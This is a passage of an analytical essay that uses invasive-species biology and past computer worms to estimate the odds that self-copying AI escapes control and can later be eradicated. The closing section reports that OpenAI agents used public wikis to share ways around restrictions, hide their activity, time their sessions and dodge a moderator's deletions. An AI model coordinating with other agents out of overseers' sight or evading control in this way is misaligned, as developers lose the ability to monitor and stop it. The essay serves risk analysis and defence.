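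Probit 9 also sets no limit on how many insects arrive alive. In a shipment with 100 insects, almost certainly none would survive treatment, but about 32 would survive out of a million spread across many shipments.

### Living organisms in ballast water

Ships take on ballast water for stability and discharge it at a later port, along with whatever is living in it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, limits how many living organisms the discharged water may contain. According to IMO's *Implementing the Ballast Water Management Convention*, each cubic metre must contain fewer than 10 living organisms of 50 micrometres or more, most of which are small drifting animals. For organisms between 10 and 50 micrometres, the limit is 10 per millilitre, or 10 million per cubic metre. These are limits on concentration, so a ship that discharges 10,000 cubic metres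 can legally release almost 100,000 of the larger organisms.

Many ships' ballast water exceeds the limits on living organisms even after treatment. Outinen, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Biological testing of ships' ballast water indicates challenges*, compiled tests of treated water from 228 ships between 2017 and 2023. Nearly all the ships met the limits for bacteria and the smaller organisms, but almost half of the samples exceeded the limit for the largest ones. Several ships were over by hundreds or thousands of organisms, and compliance did not improve over the years. Experts who met in May 2024 also put compliance with the limit for the largest organisms at about 50%. Bailey, Henein and colleagues, in *Implementation of the Ballast Water Management Convention*, list muddy water and poorly maintained equipment among the difficulties.

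The Maritime Executive (2024) cites an analysis in which 95% of ballast water treatment systems passed their tests at installation, but more than 30% failed later port inspections. Governments adopted the Ballast Water Management (BWM) Convention in 2004, and all ships it covers have had to meet its limits since September 2024. In an inspection campaign that ended in November 2025, failures of the treatment technology still accounted for 46% of the faults serious enough to detain a ship, according to RINA's *The BWM Convention compliance myth* (2026).

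### Beetles in wooden pallets

Wooden pallets and crates can carry beetle larvae deep in the wood. A 2002 international standard, ISPM 15, requires exporters to either fumigate the wood or keep its core at 56°C for 30 minutes, and then stamp it. The original aim was to "practically eliminate" the risk from most of the pests concerned. A 2009 revision changed the aim to reducing the risk significantly.

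*Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15* (Haack, Britton and colleagues, 2014) compared random inspections at American ports before and after the United States introduced the standard in 2005 and 2006. The share of consignments with live wood-boring insects fell from between 0.17% and 0.25% to between 0.11% and 0.12%, depending on the countries and dates included. That is a drop of 36% to 52%, but only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant, even at a lenient threshold. A 90% drop would almost certainly have shown up in a sample of that size.

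The standard may have achieved more than this comparison suggests, because some exporters probably began treating their wood before the records start in 2003. Inspectors in New Zealand found live insects in 4.3% of consignments between 1989 and 1991, and if that was the starting rate, the long-term reduction would be about 97%. However, a second New Zealand survey in 1993 found them in only 0.67%. Its inspectors looked in from the container doors and probably missed some insects, but the difference still makes 4.3% a doubtful global baseline.

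*Wood borer detection rates on wood packaging materials entering the United States* (Haack, Hardin and colleagues, 2022) extended the record to 2020, bringing the total to 87,571 consignments.

| Period | Consignments with live wood borers |
|---|---|
| 2003–2004, before the standard | 0.34% |
| 2005–2006, introduction | 0.13% |
| 2007–2009 | 0.18% |
| 2010–2020, with new limits on bark | 0.22% |

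For packaging in general sea cargo, the rate barely fell, from 0.40% before the standard to 0.37% in the last period. From 2006, the study counted only wood with the official stamp. Some insects probably survived the heat, some treatment chambers have cold spots, and some exporters stamp wood they haven't treated. Inspectors have no effective way to test whether wood has been treated.

The volume of containers entering the United States grew by 68% between 2003 and 2020. If wooden packaging grew at the same pace, a 36% lower infestation rate would still mean about 8% more infested consignments than before the standard. The 2014 study estimated that 13,000 infested containers were arriving each year.

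### Checking what inspectors missed

Inspectors miss some pests, so these rates are probably too low. An agency can estimate how many they miss with a leakage survey, a thorough re-check of a random sample of what has passed inspection. The 2022 study had no such survey for wooden packaging.

Between July 2024 and June 2025, New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries (MPI) re-checked 13,316 air passengers and their baggage after airport screening. MPI's *The Border Space Newsletter Issue 63 Aug25* (2025) reports that 98.94% met the rules, against a target of 98.5%, which leaves about 140 people (1.06%) who did not. *MPI reports passenger compliance up* (2021), from the New Zealand kiwifruit industry body KVH, says the share that broke the rules was 4.7% in 2012, before MPI introduced much stricter auditing.

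Fewer people get through with the most dangerous items. In the previous year's survey, 99.7% of passengers complied with the rules on goods that might carry foot-and-mouth disease or fruit flies, according to MPI's *The Border Space Newsletter Issue 57 August 2024* (2024). But 618,475 passengers and crew arrived during that survey, so the other 0.3% would be about 1,900 people. Most of their goods probably carried no pest, since a forgotten apple is only dangerous if it contains larvae.

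### The tens rule

The best-known estimate of how many introductions succeed is the tens rule, which the British ecologist Mark Williamson developed with K. C. Brown in 1986 and Alastair Fitter in 1996, mainly from British records. Under the rule, about one in ten imported species appears in the wild, one in ten of those becomes established, and one in ten of the established species becomes a pest, or about one in 1,000 of all imported species.

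Williamson and Fitter's rule accepted anything from 5% to 20% as "ten", so the result could lie anywhere between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 125. They also listed exceptions that succeeded much more often, such as birds in Hawaii and insects released to control pests.

Later data fit the rule badly. In 2005, Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer studied vertebrates that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species became established, and about half of those spread. Jeschke and Petr Pyšek later proposed replacing the rule's 10% with about 50% for vertebrates and 25% for other organisms. These percentages may be too high, because failed introductions often go unrecorded, but they make the tens rule a poor basis for reassurance.

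More fundamentally, the tens rule doesn't give anyone guarding a border the probability that a single arrival will succeed. It counts species, and a species that "succeeded" may have arrived once or thousands of times.

### Why numbers matter

Propagule pressure fills that gap, because it counts individual arrivals instead of species. If each arrival independently has a probability $p$ of founding a lasting population, the chance that at least one of $N$ arrivals succeeds is

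$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

The term $(1 - p)^N$ is the chance that every arrival fails. It has the same form as the probit 9 calculation, with a founding population in place of a surviving insect.

| Arrivals | Chance of establishment if $p = 0.01$ | Chance of establishment if $p = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

If each arrival becomes ten times less likely to take hold but ten times as many arrive, the expected number that take hold stays the same. Growth in container traffic therefore matters as much as the infestation rate.

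Among the birds that settlers released in New Zealand, species released more often and in larger groups were more likely to become established. Settlers may have released more of the birds that suited the country anyway, so experiments provide cleaner evidence. Jane Memmott and colleagues released a small sap-sucking insect on broom plants in New Zealand, in groups of 2 to 270. Larger groups were more likely to survive, although group size mattered only in the first year.

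For AI, this implies that many failed escapes are no sign of safety if the number of attempts keeps growing, as it may when companies deploy more agents. Suppose 1,000 AI systems try to establish copies outside their developers' control and all of them fail. By the same arithmetic as the probit 9 test, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the next 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

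The failures might mean that the internet is unsuitable for such systems, which would be somewhat reassuring if conditions weren't changing quickly. Claude's success rate in Palisade's server tests rose steeply within nine months, whereas a beetle in a pallet has much the same abilities as its ancestors.

### Small populations and long delays

The formula treats 100 insects in one crate the same as 100 insects scattered across a country, even though the scattered insects may never find one another. Biologists call this problem an Allee effect, after the zoologist Warder Clyde Allee. Individuals do worse when few others of their kind are nearby, because they may fail to find mates or may need a group to hunt or defend themselves. If the effect is strong enough, a population below some threshold shrinks even in a place where a larger one would grow.

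Spongy moths escaped in Massachusetts and spread, but small colonies far ahead of the main American population often die out on their own. Females of the European strain cannot fly, and where moths are scarce, many females never mate.

Allee effects also suggest the packaging standard does more good than infestation rates show. In an example from the 2022 study by Haack and colleagues, a container of untreated pallets could hold, at worst, 1,672 emerald ash borers, an Asian beetle that kills ash trees. If only one pallet were infested and treatment killed 95% of its larvae, about two would remain. Inspectors would record both containers as infested, but two beetles are much less likely to found a population, and half the time they would be the same sex. The study also notes that few new wood borers seem to have become established in the United States in the last decade, despite growth in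 trade.

That may be partly because nobody has found them yet. When officials discovered Asian longhorned beetles in South Carolina in 2020, the infestation was at least seven years old. Some of this delay, or lag phase, comes from the way populations grow. A population that starts with one individual and doubles every year takes more than 13 years to reach 10,000, and people may not notice it before then. By then, it is usually much harder to remove.

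Other lags end when something in the environment changes. The Chinese banyan, a fig tree, grew in Florida gardens for decades without spreading, because it could not make fertile seed until its pollinating wasp arrived. The German ecologist Ingo Kowarik found that the lag before introduced trees and shrubs around Berlin started spreading averaged 147 years.

### A crayfish that needs no mate

The marbled crayfish is probably the closest animal equivalent to copied software. It appeared in the German aquarium trade in the 1990s, and biologists know of no males. Each female lays hundreds of unfertilised eggs that hatch into genetic copies of herself, so a single animal released from a tank can found a population. Genome sequencing published in 2018 by Frank Lyko's group in Heidelberg indicated that all marbled crayfish descend from one recent clone. In Madagascar, the area they occupied grew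 from roughly 1,000 to 100,000 square kilometres between 2007 and 2017.

A copied program needs no mate either, so AI replicators would presumably escape the most common Allee effect, and one working copy could be enough to establish a population. That copy could still lose its server before it replicates, just as a lone crayfish can starve or be eaten by a heron before it breeds.

Some AI replicators might still need a minimum number of machines. Anthropic's researchers had to split one model across 15 TV boxes, so such a replicator could not run on fewer than 15. This would be a different sort of Allee effect, and it would weaken as smaller models improved, because a model that fits on one machine has no such threshold.

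## How often does eradication succeed?

Teams that try to remove an invasive animal from a whole island succeed 88% of the time, according to the largest database of such attempts. Campaigns against plant pests, weeds and plant diseases succeed about half the time, and the odds fall as the infested area grows. Success can also be temporary. The United States eradicated the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living animals, in 1966, but by mid-November 2026 officials had confirmed 128 new cases.

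### The island record

The 88% figure comes from Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, who analysed 1,550 attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Each attempt covers one species on one island, so a team that targets both rats and cats on the same island makes two attempts. Some of the 1,550 were unfinished or only planned. Of the 1,394 with a known result, 146 failed and 1,081 succeeded. In the other 167, the team removed the species but it later returned. The success rate leaves out these reinvasions:

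$$\frac{1{,}081}{1{,}081 + 146} = 88\%.$$

An eradication followed by reinvasion can fairly count as a success when judging a poison or a trapping method, since the team did remove every animal. It should count as a failure when measuring how often islands stay clear, which lowers the success rate to 78%. The size of this drop varies a lot between species.

| Target | Attempts, without reinvasions | Success rate | Rate if reinvasions count as failures |
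|---|---|---|---|
| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 51 | 96% | 84% |
| Goats and other hoofed mammals, except pigs | 163 | 92% | 90% |
| Rabbits and hares | 81 | 91% | 90% |
| Rats | 619 | 88% | 72% |
| Cats | 92 | 87% | 82% |
| House mice | 70 | 73% | 66% |

Rats later returned to a fifth of the islands that teams had cleared of them. Rats swim well and stow away on boats, whereas goats usually reach islands only when people bring them.

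Spatz and colleagues also excluded many of the database's 2,166 attempts because they had poor data, covered only part of an island, were trials, or targeted domestic animals. They acknowledge that conservationists under-report failures. Under-reporting probably matters less than it seems, because even if only half of all failures were reported, the success rate would still be 79%.

A more serious bias is that managers choose which islands to attempt, and they prefer those where they expect to succeed and can afford the work. The record therefore contains few hopeless cases. Half of the successful rat eradications were on islands of roughly 10 hectares or less. On islands with human residents, the success rate for all species was 82%.

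Climate also affects the success rate. *Factors associated with rodent eradication failure* (Holmes et al., 2015) cites success rates for rats of 81% in the tropics and 92% elsewhere. Tropical rats can breed all year if there is enough food, and land crabs there often eat the bait.

Even within the tropics, results vary widely. *Invasive rodent eradications in French Pacific islands* (Weiss, Brescia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 85 attempts on 77 islands and counted an attempt as a success if monitoring at least two years later found no rodents. In New Caledonia and Wallis, where the islands were smaller than 60 hectares, 90% of attempts succeeded. In French Polynesia, where the islands were larger, 56% did. Nearly all the teams used the same poison, so differences in poison cannot explain much of the gap. Island size probably explains part of it, but the two groups of islands also differ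 in other ways, such as vegetation and how hard they are to reach.

### Why larger infestations are harder to remove

The record is worse for insects, weeds and plant diseases. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) examined 173 campaigns, more than two-thirds of them on mainlands, and found that 51% had succeeded. The rate was 67% for infestations smaller than 4,905 hectares (about 49 square kilometres) and 33% for larger ones. The exact threshold means little, because it is the size that best separated successes from failures in this sample. In greenhouses and other indoor sites, 92% of campaigns succeeded. Greenhouse walls limit spread, and owners have a strong financial reason to complete the eradication.

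Part of the gap between 51% and 88% comes from how researchers count unfinished campaigns. Pluess and colleagues treated every campaign still running at the end of 2009 as a failure, while Spatz and colleagues left unfinished attempts out. *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2014) covers 672 programmes against insects and their relatives, with 395 classed as successes, 110 as failures and 167 as in progress or unknown. The success rate is 78% if the unresolved programmes are left out and 59% if they are counted as failures.

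Tobin and colleagues also found that the outcome depended on the size of the infested area and on how easily people could detect the species. Larger infestations cost more to tackle, but a programme's cost did not determine whether it succeeded.

The evidence on speed is less consistent. *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012), a separate analysis of 136 campaigns, tested four factors that experts thought important: the infestation's extent, reaction time, knowledge of the species, and whether the site was an island. Only the extent clearly mattered. National campaigns succeeded 32% of the time, well below the rate for local ones.

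In the larger sample, however, campaigns that began within about four years of the pest's arrival or detection did better. For infestations above the 4,905-hectare threshold, 47% of campaigns that started within 11 months succeeded, compared with 15% of those that started later. The smaller study may have missed this effect because 74% of its campaigns started within a year, leaving few slow responses for comparison. Starting early probably helps mainly by keeping the infestation small.

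Eradication is less likely to succeed when an infestation covers a larger area. The clearest evidence comes from the California Department of Food and Agriculture's records of 53 infestations of 18 weed species.

| Infested area | Eradicated | Still in progress | Share eradicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 87% |
| 0.1–1 hectare | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 1–100 hectares | 5 | 9 | 36% |
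| 100–1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | 0% |

Workers had already spent an average of 42,751 hours on each of the four largest infestations. The smallest successful eradications took an average of 63 hours. Even the three successful eradications above 100 hectares each required workers to treat less than one hectare, scattered across a much wider area that they had to search.

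A simple calculation suggests why area matters so much. Suppose a team has a probability $s$ of completely clearing any one hectare, and that each hectare is independent of the others. Its chance of clearing all $A$ hectares is

$$S = s^A.$$

If $s$ is 99.9%, the team has a 90% chance of clearing 100 hectares, a 37% chance of clearing 1,000, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of clearing 10,000. Real success rates fall more slowly with area because hectares are not independent, and a bait that works in one tends to work in the others. Still, a team clearing a larger area needs a lower failure rate per hectare to have the same chance of success.

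Some very large campaigns have worked. British trappers removed the coypu, a big South American rodent, from about 19,000 square kilometres of England. In North and South Carolina, a 45-year campaign reduced the area infested with witchweed, a parasite of maize and other crops, from 20,000 square kilometres to 28. It cost more than $250 million and had not yet eradicated the weed.

### What eradication requires

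In 1995, the Australian researchers Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien set out conditions for eradicating vertebrate pests that planners still use. An eradication team must be able to reach every animal that could breed. It must remove animals faster than they reproduce, even when only a few are left. There must be no way for new animals to arrive. The team also needs enough money, public support and legal authority to finish.

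Weeds often fail to meet the first condition because their seeds can survive in the soil for years after workers pull up every visible plant. Only four of 30 plant eradication projects on the Galápagos Islands succeeded.

Feral pigs on California's Santa Catalina Island show why the rate of removal matters. In 1980, researchers estimated that the island had between 1,260 and 2,040 pigs. From November 1990 to October 2001, hunters and trappers killed at least 11,855, yet perhaps 300 were still alive at the end. For the first few years the aim was only to reduce the population, so the survivors had time to breed and replace many of the pigs that had been killed.

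*Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* ranks preventing re-entry as the most important condition for success, whatever the situation. Teams cleared rats from islands in 88% of attempts but kept the islands clear in 72%.

Public support is hardest to keep near the end of an eradication, when the last few animals take the most work to find and people can no longer see a problem. *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* lists public support among the conditions that favour success, along with early detection and a target that breeds and spreads slowly and is easy to find when rare.

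### Rats on South Georgia

South Georgia, a British territory in the South Atlantic, met all these conditions despite its size. Rats had arrived on sealing and whaling ships and ate the eggs and chicks of seabirds and of the South Georgia pipit, a songbird found nowhere else. The South Georgia Heritage Trust, a Scottish charity, dropped poisoned bait from helicopters in 2011, 2013 and 2015. The bait covered more than 1,000 square kilometres, about eight times the area of the largest island previously cleared of rodents.

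To put bait within reach of every rat, pilots used satellite navigation to fly overlapping strips. The poison, brodifacoum, takes several days to kill, so rats don't learn to associate the bait with illness. Glaciers that rats could not cross divided the island into zones, which let the team clear one zone and return two years later for the next without rats moving back into the first. But the glaciers were retreating, and if the trust had waited much longer, some of the zones would have merged.

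Searchers returned in the southern summer of 2017–18 with trained dogs and thousands of detection devices. They found no rats, and in May 2018 the trust declared the island free of rodents. By the formula above, a 90% chance of clearing 100,000 hectares would require a failure rate of about one in a million per hectare. The team could achieve a failure rate near that because the same careful method worked across the whole island.

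### Mice on Gough Island

Gough Island, also a British territory in the South Atlantic, covers only 65 square kilometres. Its house mice eat seabird chicks alive, including those of the critically endangered Tristan albatross. In the southern winter of 2021, a team led by the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British charity, used helicopters to spread bait containing the same poison as on South Georgia across the island. That December, a camera recorded a live mouse. Searchers later found more, and the mouse population recovered.

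The baiting probably killed nearly every mouse. If the island had 200,000 mice, a treatment as effective as probit 9, the standard for killing insects in fruit, would leave about six alive. Each mouse's chance of surviving would have to be below about 1 in 4 million for a 95% chance of leaving none.

Mice are harder to eradicate than rats partly because each mouse uses a smaller area, so a gap in the bait too small to save a rat may contain a mouse's entire home range. On Gough, slugs may also have eaten some of the bait before mice could find it. Seabirds bred much more successfully in the season after the baiting, but a few surviving mice were enough to undo an operation that had cost millions of pounds.

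### The screwworm's return

The screwworm campaign covered a much larger area than any island project and used a method that becomes more effective as the pest becomes rarer. Female screwworm flies lay their eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and the larvae eat the living flesh. A female usually mates only once, and the American entomologists Edward Knipling and Raymond Bushland realised that she would leave no offspring if her mate was sterile. They proposed rearing enormous numbers of flies, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them. In 1954, a trial eliminated the fly from the Caribbean island of Curaçao within months.

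Knipling's model of this sterile insect technique is simple. Suppose there are $F_n$ wild females in generation $n$ and as many wild males, and that workers release $S$ sterile males in every generation. If each female with a fertile mate leaves $R$ daughters, the next generation will have

$$F_{n+1} = R F_n \times \frac{F_n}{F_n + S}$$

females. The fraction is the chance that a female's mate is fertile. With $R = 5$, a wild population of one million females would grow fivefold in a generation if nobody intervened. Releasing nine million sterile males per generation has the following effect.

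| Generation | Wild females | Share with a fertile mate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 500,000 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 131,600 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 9,500 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50 | 0.0006% |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | – |

The last animals are the hardest to remove by hunting, but releasing sterile flies works best when few wild flies remain, because almost every male that a wild female meets is then sterile. The releases thus create an artificial Allee effect.

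The method also shrinks the wild population only if sterile males outnumber wild males by more than $R - 1$ to one, which is four to one in this example. Nine million sterile males can therefore control up to 2.25 million wild ones. If there are more wild males than that, the wild population grows despite the releases, and the same number of sterile flies becomes less effective each generation.

The United States considered the screwworm eradicated in 1966 (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). But flies kept arriving from Mexico, and in 1972 American ranches had tens of thousands of cases. The United States and its partners then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America. By 2006 they had reached eastern Panama, where the land is narrow enough to defend. Aircraft dropped sterile flies there every week to stop the fly returning from South America.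 The programme had eradicated the fly north of this barrier, but the barrier itself was containment and needed funding indefinitely.

The barrier held until 2023, when Panama and Costa Rica identified a new outbreak. The fly moved north through Central America and reached southern Mexico in late 2024, probably helped by people transporting infested cattle. A factory in southern Mexico could once produce about 500 million sterile flies a week, but it had closed after the fly disappeared from the region. The remaining factory, in Panama, could produce about 100 million a week. That was ample for a narrow barrier but far too few for an outbreak spanning several countries, which is consistent with the tipping point in Knipling's model.

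In 2026 the fly reappeared in American livestock, and the US Department of Agriculture had counted 27 cases by 28 June (Ramirez 2026, *Total confirmed screwworm cases rises to 27, 6 inactive*). For a while the response seemed to be working. The department reopened an Arizona port to Mexican cattle in August, and Texas lifted some of its infested zones in September, according to *Current Status of New World Screwworm*, a page from the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS).

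Cases then rose sharply. Gibbs reported 116 by 6 November, nearly 55% more than on 29 October. Officials classed 60 of these as inactive, meaning that the animal needed no more treatment, not that the surrounding area was free of flies. Kite (2026), in *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*, reported a total of 128 across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 12 November. Scott (2026), in *More New World screwworm cases are detected in Texas, New Mexico*, reported on 2 December that cases had risen during November and that all three states had detections and restrictions on moving livestock.

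This outbreak is still small compared with the one in 1972. The case counts cannot show whether reopening the port contributed to the rise, or whether the fly has become established in the United States or keeps arriving from Mexico. An established population would have to be removed, while repeated arrivals would continue until Mexico had its own outbreak under control.

### Islands and open networks

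Applying this record to AI is an inference, but the conditions for eradication carry over fairly directly. A single organisation's network is the closest equivalent of a small island. Its staff have the ability and authority to list the machines, cut outside connections, wipe the disks and reinstall clean software. If they discover an AI replicator early and it has not spread beyond the network, they should have a good chance of removing every copy, though there are too few cases to put a percentage on that chance.

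On the open internet, defenders would struggle to meet any of the conditions. They could not list every machine, and the owner of an infected TV box might never know it was infected. Removing copies one at a time would be too slow if the population doubled every few days. Anyone who had saved the replicator's weights could cause a reinvasion by releasing it again. No single authority could order a clean-up in every country. The 88% rate comes from isolated places that people chose partly because they expected to succeed, so it is almost no guide to the odds on an open network. A closer but still loose comparison is with the Californian weeds that had spread over more than 1,000 hectares, where four attempts produced no eradications.

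Defenders would also have much less time to respond to an AI outbreak. A pest that doubles in number every year multiplies 16-fold during a four-year delay. An AI replicator that doubled every three days would grow as much in 12 days. Defenders should measure their response time in doublings rather than months and, before an outbreak starts, give someone the authority to disconnect machines.

The sterile insect technique has no obvious equivalent for AI, because a program can be copied without a mate. Like hunters trying to eradicate an invasive species, defenders would have the most trouble finding the last copies. If they cannot reach every copy, containment is a more realistic aim than eradication. They would need to keep the reproduction number below 1 by repairing vulnerable machines and blocking access to computing power. As in Panama, they would have to keep funding the work after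 new cases became rare, and keep enough spare capacity to deal with an outbreak if containment failed.

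## Have self-copying programs ever been wiped out?

At least one self-copying program has been wiped out. The Morris worm spread across the early internet in November 1988 and was gone within days. Later programs have lasted much longer. Conficker still infected nearly a million computers six years after defenders cut it off from its makers, and criminals rebuilt Emotet within ten months of a police operation that seized its servers.

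Removing a self-copying program can involve three separate jobs: stopping its makers from sending it orders, cleaning the infected machines, and fixing the software flaw, weak password or careless habit that let it in. A worm may keep copying itself after its makers lose control of it, and it can reinfect a cleaned machine if the original weakness remains.

### The Morris worm

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988. It broke into two types of computer running versions of the Unix operating system by exploiting flaws in their mail and user-lookup programs and by guessing passwords. The usual estimate, which began as a guess, is that it infected 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet.

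The worm was easy to notice because copies piled up on the same machines until the machines could barely run. Morris had programmed it to ignore signs of an existing infection one time in seven and install itself anyway, so that administrators couldn't keep it out with a fake sign.

The worm was also easy to remove, because it ran only in memory and restarting a machine erased it. But restarted machines could be infected again, so programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analyzed the worm and sent out repairs within a day or two. Some institutions had disconnected from the network for safety, which also delayed the repair instructions.

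The 1988 internet met most of the conditions for eradicating a pest from an island. It was small, nearly every machine had a professional administrator, and nobody released the Morris worm again.

### Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008, shortly after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it exploited. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords.

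To receive orders, each infected machine generated 250 new web addresses a day and tried to contact them. The worm's makers needed to register only one address, while defenders had to block all 250. A coalition of companies and researchers mostly managed this and redirected the machines' requests to its own servers, a technique called sinkholing. It failed twice in March 2009, and the makers used these failures to upgrade part of the network to a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. Even so, the coalition largely cut the makers off, and they eventually abandoned the worm.

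The machines remained infected. The defenders could see them trying to connect but could not order them to delete the worm, because Conficker accepted only instructions digitally signed by its makers. Owners or their internet providers had to clean the machines one by one, and the worm made this harder by turning off Windows updates and blocking security companies' websites.

| Date | Estimated infected machines |
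|---|---|
| January 2009 | 9–15 million |
| Early 2011 | 1.7 million to more than 5 million |
| 2014 | Nearly 1 million |
| Mid-2015 | 400,000 |
| 2019 | 500,000 |

These estimates come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little. Sinkholes record internet addresses, and one computer may appear under several in a week, so counting addresses can overstate the number of infected computers tenfold.

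Asghari and colleagues corrected for this as far as they could and measured how fast each country cleaned up. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall below one:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.63^{30} \approx 1.$$

Even this may be optimistic, because the same rate would have left about 100,000 infections in 2019, a fifth of the estimate for that year. The last infected machines are probably the ones whose owners never update or check them.

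Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers notify customers and clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found that these centres had no visible effect on Conficker, and that infected machines seemed to be cleaned even more slowly than old Windows XP machines were replaced. Some providers may have seen little reason to remove a worm that no longer received commands. But the infected machines were vulnerable to other attackers. Up to 10% of the computers in Gameover Zeus, a later criminal network, also carried Conficker, according to *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*.

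Cleaning did not always last, either. The Honeynet Project, a group of volunteer security researchers, wrote a tool that removed Conficker from a running computer. After organisations reported that cleaned machines were being reinfected when they restarted, the group wrote a second tool to "vaccinate" them.

### Mirai and Emotet

Mirai infected cameras, routers and video recorders in 2016 by trying about 60 common factory passwords. At its peak it ran on some 600,000 devices, and its operators used them to flood websites with traffic. Like the Morris worm, it ran only in memory, so unplugging a camera removed it. But if the owner did not change the password, another copy could reinfect the camera within minutes.

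The three men behind Mirai pleaded guilty in 2017, but their arrest could not eliminate it because one of them had published the source code in autumn 2016. Other criminals added new attacks and launched their own versions. Aisuru, a network built on the leaked code, was still breaking records for the size of its attacks in 2025. Kimwolf, the network of hijacked TV boxes whose computing power Anthropic estimated, is closely related to Aisuru.

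Emotet spread by email. It stole messages from an infected computer and replied to them with a malicious attachment, which the recipient had to open to become infected. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021, when police from eight countries took over Emotet's servers. German police then used those servers to send out an update that made Emotet delete itself on 25 April 2021. Conficker's signature checks on updates had prevented this approach.

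Emotet returned in November 2021. Some of its operators were still free, and a second criminal network, TrickBot, installed a new version on computers it already controlled. By early 2022 Emotet was on about 130,000 machines. The police had cleared the earlier infections well, but Emotet was reintroduced from outside, as rats can return by boat to a cleared island. It faded only in 2023, after Microsoft had begun to block by default the hidden programs in Emotet's attachments. The block may have been a cause, though the operators could also have moved on to other work.

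| Program | Control cut off | Machines cleaned | Hole closed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | It had no working control channel | Yes, by restarting | Yes, within days | Gone |
| Conficker | Mostly, in 2009 | Slowly | Only where owners installed the repair | About 500,000 infections in 2019 |
| Mirai | Only for some of its many networks | Briefly, by restarting | Rarely | Descendants still active in 2025 |
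| Emotet | Yes, in January 2021 | Yes, in April 2021 | Not until 2022, and then partly | Back in November 2021 |

The implications for AI are inferences, and they depend on the replicator. An AI replicator that carries its own weights may have no controller to cut off and no channel for a deletion order. It may also use many security holes, as the University of Toronto's experimental worm did, so fixing one would not stop it. Saved weights would allow new releases, as Mirai's leaked code did.

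An agent that runs on someone else's model is easier to disable than Conficker, which kept working on infected machines after they lost contact with its controller. Cutting the agent off from its model is nearly as effective as cleaning the machine, unless the agent finds another model.

### Deleting messages from a German wiki

In 2026 a moderator of a German programmers' wiki tried to delete text that AI agents kept putting back. Reuters reported on 4 September, in a story Geo News carried as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI's agents had turned the wiki into a message board. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, had found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents.

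The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents left roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had given them timed research tasks, and they used the wiki to share answers, ways around restrictions and advice on hiding what they were doing. Some pages helped them work out when their sessions were about to end.

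The dates come mostly from Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*:

- **24 May:** Agents began posting on the wiki.
- **2 June:** A moderator noticed and started to clean up.
- **16 June:** Activity surged, with about 13,000 edits in the following week, or one every 47 seconds.
- **19 June:** Agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They made backup pages with names beginning "ZZZ" and told other agents where to look.
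- **21 June:** Visitors from OpenAI's own network appeared on the site.
- **22 June:** The editing stopped.
- **1–2 July:** A last burst of edits appeared, on a different topic.

Only messages persisted on the wiki, and none of these accounts describes an agent copying its weights or setting itself up on a new machine. The posts were also not clearly prompt-borne replicators, meaning text that causes agents to copy it. Agents did copy text to new pages so that others would find it, but they seem to have done so because it helped with their tasks.

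The case still shows why removal is difficult. A person deleting pages by hand could not keep up with an edit every 47 seconds, and because the deletions were in alphabetical order, the agents could tell which pages would last longest. Rats can also learn to avoid a control measure, which is why the team on South Georgia used a slow-acting poison, but rats cannot leave each other written warnings as agents can. Defenders should assume that agents can read public deletion records, and should delete pages all at once or in an unpredictable order.

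The activity continued after the moderator deleted the agents' messages. Willison presumes that it ended because OpenAI shut the agents down, which fits with the visit from OpenAI's network the day before. Stopping the agents would have been much harder if they had been running on thousands of strangers' computers.

Clearing one site would not have been enough. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported that agents had made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry teacher's wiki between May and July and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. Nobody has established how they chose the German wiki. Willison suggests that the model may have learned where to look during training. If so, new agents could still have found places to leave messages even after every earlier message was deleted.

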